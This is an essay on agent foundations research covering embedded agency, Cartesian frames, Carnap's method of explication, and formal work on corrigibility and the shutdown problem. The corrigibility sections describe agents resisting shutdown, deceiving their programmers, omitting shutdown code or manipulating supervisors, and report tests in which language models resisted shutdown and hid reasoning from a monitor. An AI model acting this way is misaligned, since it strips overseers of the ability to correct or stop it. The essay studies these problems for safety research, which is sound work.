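An agent is roughly something that chooses actions to achieve goals, so a theory of agency has to include optimization. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the standard theory with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, works the same way. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers.

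Emmy, their other character, is playing real life, and four things change:

- She has no fixed channels for input and output, and her choice is one more fact about the world. It is unclear what it means for her to compare the action she takes with the ones she doesn't. This is the problem of decision theory.
- She is smaller than the world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She needs another way to model the world, and a theory of logical uncertainty would be part of it.
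- She can improve herself or build a more intelligent successor, and has to make sure that the result still serves her goals.
- She consists of parts, and some of them may start to pursue goals of their own. A subsystem whose job is to make money might recommend plans that ruin everything else she cares about.

The first problem appears even in a trivial choice. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If the program finds one, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect no such proof to exist.

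Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

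The agent's logic is valid, but it mistakenly treats "if I take the $10" as an ordinary logical condition, when it needs to know what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant had no satisfactory formal account of what "would" means here. They concluded that nobody could yet say, even in theory, what optimization is for an agent like Emmy.

### Cartesian frames

A year later Garrabrant proposed a definition that drops some of the assumptions behind Alexei. In *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of option and state. The definition does not mention inputs, outputs or time. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, his longer account, describes a frame as one way of dividing the world into agent and environment, and many frames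 can fit the same set of worlds.

In his main example, an agent takes or leaves an umbrella, and it either rains or stays sunny. Suppose the agent gets wet only if it rains and the agent has no umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry | dry |
| Leave the umbrella | wet | dry |

An agent can ensure a fact if at least one row of the table contains only worlds in which the fact holds. It can prevent the fact if at least one row contains no such world. It controls the fact if it can do both. This agent can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent this, because the sun may shine. So it doesn't control whether it stays dry, though it does control whether it has an umbrella. A weather forecast would not give it control over staying dry, since no policy gets the agent wet on a sunny day.

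Another of Garrabrant's cases adds a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains a world without the agent in it, so the agent can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, and it controls nothing. Garrabrant calls this result counter-intuitive, but he kept the definition of control because it has other useful properties. One can avoid the result by looking only at what the agent can ensure, or by asking what it controls assuming no meteor strikes.

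In a Cartesian frame, no agent can both control and observe the same fact, provided the environment has at least one possible state. Observing a fact means being able to act on it: for any two options, the agent has a third that matches the first if the fact holds and the second if it doesn't. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether a lamp is on. Because it controls this, it would have one option that guarantees the lamp is off and another that guarantees it is on. Because it observes this, it would also have a third option that matches the first if the lamp is on and the second if it is off. Under the third option, the lamp would be off if it is on, and on if it is off, which is impossible.

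The definition thus yields theorems but is less similar to ordinary ideas of control. Carnap accepted the same trade in the zoologists' definition of fish, which excludes whales. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), who presented the theory to philosophers, hoped to use it on other questions too. A sales department can count as a subagent of its company, and a person who has made a commitment can count as a subagent of their earlier self, who had more options. They expected this idea of subagents to help with the question of whether rational people can form an irrational group.

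Garrabrant deliberately left goals out of the theory because he wanted to describe what an agent could do before adding anything about what it wants. As a result, agent and environment are interchangeable. If the rows and columns of the umbrella table are swapped, the weather becomes the agent. It can also ensure dryness, by being sunny, and can't ensure wetness. A frame makes the idea of having options exact, but it can't be used to determine whether the thing with the options is an agent in the sense that worried Soares.

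### The objection that explication changes the subject

Someone who asks whether she can control getting wet may feel that Garrabrant's definition answers a different question. The philosopher Peter Strawson made this objection to Carnap's whole method in 1963, arguing that it changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. In a passage quoted by Maher (2007) in *Explication Defended*, Strawson says that offering exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by an everyday one is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

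Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. He added that nobody accuses a bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife by cutting thin slices with a special instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought nothing is lost if a philosophical problem disappears when stated exactly, because only the vague wording had created it.

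Maher finds Carnap's reply to Strawson inadequate because Strawson's philosopher has a question about the ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist in Carnap's analogy never had a question about pocketknives. Maher defends explication on other grounds. Trying to restate a question exactly often shows that it was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concept matches the old one in known cases, a result about the new concept is some evidence about the old one. One can also translate a formal proof back into ordinary terms and check whether it is still convincing.

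*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 AI Alignment Forum post by jbkjr, led to a dispute that tests these arguments. The post draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The post recommends that researchers ask how well this strategy predicts an AI system's behaviour, given what the observer knows, instead of asking whether the system "is" an agent.

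Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed, but replied that anyone who accepts this definition should conclude that "AI risk wasn't actually about agency". The argument for AI risk predicts that a system will do something new and catastrophic once it operates in the world, and people usually explain this by saying the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. On Dennett's definition, calling the system an agent means only that ascribing goals to it predicts its behaviour well. Ascribing goals has worked in situations where nobody died, and Shah asked why it should keep working when the prediction is human extinction. He thought the argument needs something more, such as facts about how the system works internally or what its training favours.

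The author replied that one can also require the ascribed goals to predict behaviour in new situations. This takes further assumptions about the system's inner workings, and the definition makes clear what those assumptions must establish. Shah accepted this.

Strawson's objection holds against the simple version of the definition. In the argument for AI risk, "agent" was supposed to explain why a system would pursue its goal in unfamiliar circumstances, and the exact concept that replaced it does not. Carnap's reply that a new tool may serve better does not help if the new concept can't provide this explanation. Maher's defence is stronger, because putting the exact concept into the argument exposed a missing premise that the vague word "agent" had hidden.

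*A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) describes a similar loss with honesty. Someone who hopes that an honest AI would be safe proposes training a second system to read facts out of the first one's internals. But honesty seemed promising because an honest mind would report everything that drives its plans, and the second system may miss what drives the first one's plans. The essay also warns against giving up a troublesome word such as "wanting" altogether, because researchers are likely to bring the concept back in disguise.

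### Whether one definition is right

Carnap's method leaves room for several explicata of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Howard Stein's point that asking which explicatum is better requires a language other than those of the candidates. The intentional stance may be useful for predicting what a familiar system will do next, and Cartesian frames for comparing what different agents could bring about.

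Soares hoped for concepts that "cleave nature at its joints", meaning that they follow real divisions in the world. He thought that such concepts, though sought for the sake of alignment, might also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a computer's calculations but doesn't speed anything up, with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not rule out that its own ideas were like probability theory in this respect, and this was one reason it kept them private.

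This view is close to Carnap's. He would count a concept that proved useful far beyond its original purpose as very fruitful, and would deny only that this made it the correct meaning of the old word. In practice, the two views lead to different expectations about how many concepts of agency researchers will need.

Recent work on AI has produced many accounts of agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) describes several before adding another. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, because different profiles call for different oversight. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros require an agent to maintain its own boundary, to have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. They conclude that current language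 models are not agents.

Fourie sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. A corporation, for example, has collective, legal, non-human agency. An AI system that could itself be held legally responsible for its actions would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, a type Fourie calls controversial. The typology is meant for cases where an AI system does harm that nobody instructed it to do, and it lets lawyers discuss the system's legal status without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. These definitions can classify the same language model differently without any of them being mistaken, if each serves its own purpose. But none of them supplies the premise that Shah found missing.

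Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, doubts that the field needs one deep new concept. His *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a common refrain among researchers influenced by MIRI, but he is about 65 percent confident that "confused" is the wrong description. He thinks decision theory, economics, learning theory and other fields already contain enough to "explicate" most of the necessary concepts, though he does not mention Carnap. He compares agency to biological life, which has general principles such as evolution and limits set by thermodynamics, but also many mechanisms that no single formula covers.

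One reply was that the refrain concerns the standard theory, in which agents maximize expected utility, and that this theory's anomalies suggest there is a better one, as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. Wyeth answered that the standard theory works well for ideal agents, and that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory for agents with limited computing power. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the standard theory as those limits are removed. This is a reasonable test for a theory of limited agents, but as Wyeth pointed out, it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

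A third commenter used the comparison with life against Wyeth. Biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal, and after Linnaeus classified the species they could easily have believed they had the concepts they needed. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling of no longer being confused, including MIRI's. But it doesn't show that a discovery like Darwin's is still to come in the study of agency, and Wyeth thought the present theory of agency was already more formal and unified than the biology of 1800.

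Wyeth agreed that researchers lack the concepts they need to align an AI system. He would rather they name specific confusions relevant to safety, such as what it means for a system to reliably let others correct it.

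## Corrigibility and the statement of the alignment problem

MIRI had already tried to define exactly what it means for a system to let others correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. An agent that maximizes some quantity will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or changes its goal. It therefore gains by preventing both, and by hiding from its makers that its goal isn't the one they intended.

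### From the informal idea to a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues first describe corrigibility in ordinary words. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to tell the programmers. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

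Soares and colleagues also give examples of agents that aren't corrigible. An agent that gains from deceiving its programmers but is penalized for it will look for ways to mislead them that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent with no incentive to deceive. Making the agent uncertain about its goal isn't enough either. An agent that has to find out what gives people inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

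For the exact version, they reduced correction to its crudest form, shutdown. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. There are two utility functions, which give outcomes a score. U_N is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five desiderata:

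1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

This model leaves out much of the informal idea. The desiderata do not cover repairing safety measures, and they cover manipulation only when it affects the button. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails, and that they did not expect to attach such buttons to real agents. In Carnap's terms, they were setting conditions for an explicatum of one small part of corrigibility.

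### Utility indifference

The simplest combination uses U_N while the button is unpressed and U_S once someone presses it. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if the button stays unpressed and 6 if someone presses it, and is sure that someone will unless it interferes. It will then give up as much as 4 units of utility to prevent the press. If it expected 12 from shutdown instead, it would give up as much as 2 to bring about the press, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers.

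Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a similar case, in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A highly intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent receives a compensation whenever someone presses the button:

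compensation = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if someone presses

In the example the compensation is 4, so the agent expects 10 either way. The compensation has to depend on what the agent does, because its prospects change. If the compensation were fixed, an agent that started out indifferent and then won a lottery would have a new reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this compensation shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any U_N merely to make the press more or less likely.

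But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that halts the machines on a shutdown command would save a little effort. Without that code, the agent expects 10.1 if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the machines keep running, and the value of that case falls from 6 to 0. The compensation rises from 4 to 10.1, so the agent expects 10.1 either way and leaves the code out. It would do this however little effort it saved and however much it lowered U_S. The proposal therefore fails the fourth desideratum completely.

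It also fails the second and third, though less obviously. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N in the unpressed case is 10. The compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that presses the button after heads. If it expected people to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

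Only the first desideratum holds without qualification. The fifth holds in the sense that the agent pursues U_N as if nobody will ever press the button, which also leads it to build the arm. Soares and colleagues thought the agent might stop building such arms if it reasoned about what its actions would cause, not about what is likely given that the button stays unpressed. That would require an account of what an action would cause, which Demski and Garrabrant still lacked in 2019. The agent's neglect of the machinery looked harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. The neglect also revealed a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata, since nobody had said how much U_N an agent should sacrifice to keep its shutdown behavior intact. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer, because the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut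 down.

### Formal results of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the five desiderata but studied a different kind of agent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent that adds up a single reward over time cannot meet all five across a class of problems. In these problems, the agent can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, and reach states that people consider catastrophic but that still earn it reward.

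Nayebi's alternative has five utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. In a one-round game, an agent following the best policy always waits for the human's decision. Another theorem limits the probability of a violation by agents that act over many steps and create other agents, when the five utilities have been learned only approximately. These guarantees depend on how Nayebi defines the utilities. For example, the agent counts as truthful if every sentence it utters is true, but an adviser can mislead people by choosing which true sentences to say.

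*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps a single reward but has the agent care only about the reward for its current action. Nayebi's impossibility proof doesn't apply to such an agent. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target, and it could first make a detour to a button that blocks these requests. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so the detour only wastes time. The agent's reward for each action is what the original goal would have yielded if it refused, even when it accepts, and accepting adds a small bonus. If the direct route with refusal is worth 10 and the detour 9, a bonus of 0.1 makes the direct route with acceptance worth 10.1, more than any alternative, so the agent goes straight to the target and stops if someone asks.

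Hudson's method meets every desideratum except the one about new agents, which an extension covers. Under certain conditions, the method doesn't reduce performance. It doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when doing so has no downside for the agent, so developers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always has at least a slight downside. Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and, as a prompt, on language models. The prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

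*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) disputes one of the desiderata. Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Because he is interested in arguments that AI could destroy humanity, he asks only whether agents would resist shutdown in catastrophic circumstances, and he finds the evidence for this weak. In the most comprehensive test he discusses, thirteen language models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. No model in the original test could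 have caused serious harm.

Thorstad and MIRI can use different definitions because they have different purposes. Thorstad also argues that existing solutions to the shutdown problem make AI systems perform considerably worse, which Hudson's method is meant to avoid. According to *The Veto Variable* (September 2026), a paper on human override, building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction is still an unsolved design problem.

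### When a machine optimizes the definition

Zoologists could leave whales out of their definition of fish without affecting the whales. But an AI system that pursues a definition as its goal may sacrifice whatever the definition omits. The agent in the machinery example gave up its shutdown code to save 0.1. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, feared omissions of this kind. Carnap's similarity criterion requires a new concept to agree with the old one only in most cases, but a system's goal has to agree with it in every case the system might bring about, including cases nobody has thought of. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject, which is a practical danger when the new concept is a system's goal.

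John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this a reason for doing agent foundations in "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" (2022). He calls a formulation the "True Name" of a concept if it still captures the concept when someone optimizes for it strongly. Most measures, including correlation, fail this test. Suppose someone wants two quantities to carry no information about each other, and tells an optimizer to reduce their correlation to zero. If one quantity is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the other is its square, their correlation is already zero, yet anyone who knows the first knows the second. Mutual information, a measure from information theory that Wentworth uses as an example, is zero only if the two quantities are independent. In Carnap's terms, it is the better explicatum for this purpose, and Wentworth's test is a stricter form of the similarity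 requirement.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI whose motivations are modeled on those of the human brain, suspects that corrigibility has no True Name, or none that would help with alignment. An AI system can avoid shutdown by disabling the shutdown button or by persuading its supervisor not to want to press it. Most people would call both incorrigible, so a definition has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that people make this distinction by asking whether a decision came from the person's own free will, which they imagine has no earlier cause. But every decision has causes, and a system that understood people well enough would see them.

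Byrnes reviews several possible replacements and rejects them all:

- One could penalize an AI system for changing what a person wants, compared with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But telling her a plain fact can change what she wants.
- Demski's "Vingean agency" describes an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. A person whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who pursues them cleverly, is still an agent in this sense.
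- The AI could inform people without caring what they end up believing or wanting. Byrnes thinks such a system would explain difficult ideas badly, because a good teacher cares whether the student understands.

*Corrigibility* has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Soares and colleagues model manipulation as an action that reduces the agent's normal utility, U_N, and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They concede that many manipulative actions don't fit this description and that an innocent action can, such as extra work on the safety of a new subagent that happens to reassure the programmers.

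Byrnes's argument about free will is less decisive than his list of failed proposals. An explicandum can rest on a false picture of the world and still have a useful explicatum, just as physics has exact replacements for some everyday notions of force and motion. Byrnes makes this comparison himself, but found no such replacement for manipulation. The failed proposals are stronger evidence because they came from people who were trying to solve the problem, though their failure doesn't rule out a better proposal.

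### Several concepts called alignment

Corrigibility is one part of alignment, and researchers disagree about what "alignment" means. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three main concepts in later work. An aligned system may be one that reliably does what its developers intend, one that doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, or one that doesn't pursue undesirable goals in the world and so won't try to take it over. The concepts also differ in what has to be aligned. People worried about social harm often apply the word to the system together with the setting in which people use it, while people worried about takeover apply it to whatever the system is optimizing for.

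Jha and colleagues argue that work on one kind of alignment can set back another. A language model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but the same improvement may give it a better understanding of its own situation, which would help a model with bad goals deceive its overseers. They conclude that no single ideal can unite the three concepts. This doesn't follow, since parts of a single goal can conflict, as they do for health when a drug helps the heart and harms the liver. Their practical advice is sounder, that researchers should say which system they are aligning and with what. Carnap complained that philosophers skip this kind of clarification.

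### Whether the research was useful

Soares and Fallenstein defended their programme with the history of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but without this idea it would be hard to explain why any shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, because they didn't trust testing alone. In one experiment, a program meant to evolve an oscillator circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have done this in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

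Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI, doubted in 2017 that this research would do much to make advanced AI safe. He expected such systems to come from machine learning, and idealized theories like AIXI had done little to help people design practical ones. MIRI answered that the theory was meant to keep developers from working blind and did not have to serve as a blueprint.

In a 2022 paper, Issa Rice and David Manheim sorted the arguments for the research into four types. The research might have useful side effects, make people less confused, let developers specify exactly what a system should do, or help them predict what it will do. Rice and Manheim point out that these arguments involve different and partly conflicting claims about where the danger comes from.

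*Corrigibility* supports the argument from confusion best. Nayebi, Hudson and Thorstad all start from its desiderata, and two of the three prove theorems about those desiderata, so the paper is fruitful by Carnap's standard for logical concepts. The paper has done less for specification or prediction. The chess analogy is also weaker than it looks, because chess players could define checkmate exactly long before Shannon, and nobody has an equally good definition of corrigible behavior.

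### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI lost confidence in its own research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy as its new top priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

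The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that the team's work would produce significant results in time. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

Lack of time was only part of the reason for the decision. A reader of *MIRI updates* asked why an organization that wants a long pause in AI development wouldn't fund the research that the pause is meant to allow time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. Opinion inside MIRI was divided. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that now underlie much discussion of agency. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)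 reports that by June 2026 the organization was publicizing media appearances and six papers by its technical governance team.

The research continues elsewhere. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group that includes Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. They plan to study what concepts are, how agents can trust one another, and the foundations of game theory. Resolution's founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

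Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay superintelligence higher. He joined partly to see whether AI can speed up the research, though he isn't sure how much it will help. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein warned that nobody can safely delegate any problem to a highly intelligent system that has incentives to deceive its programmers. They gave the design of correctable agents as an example of such a problem.
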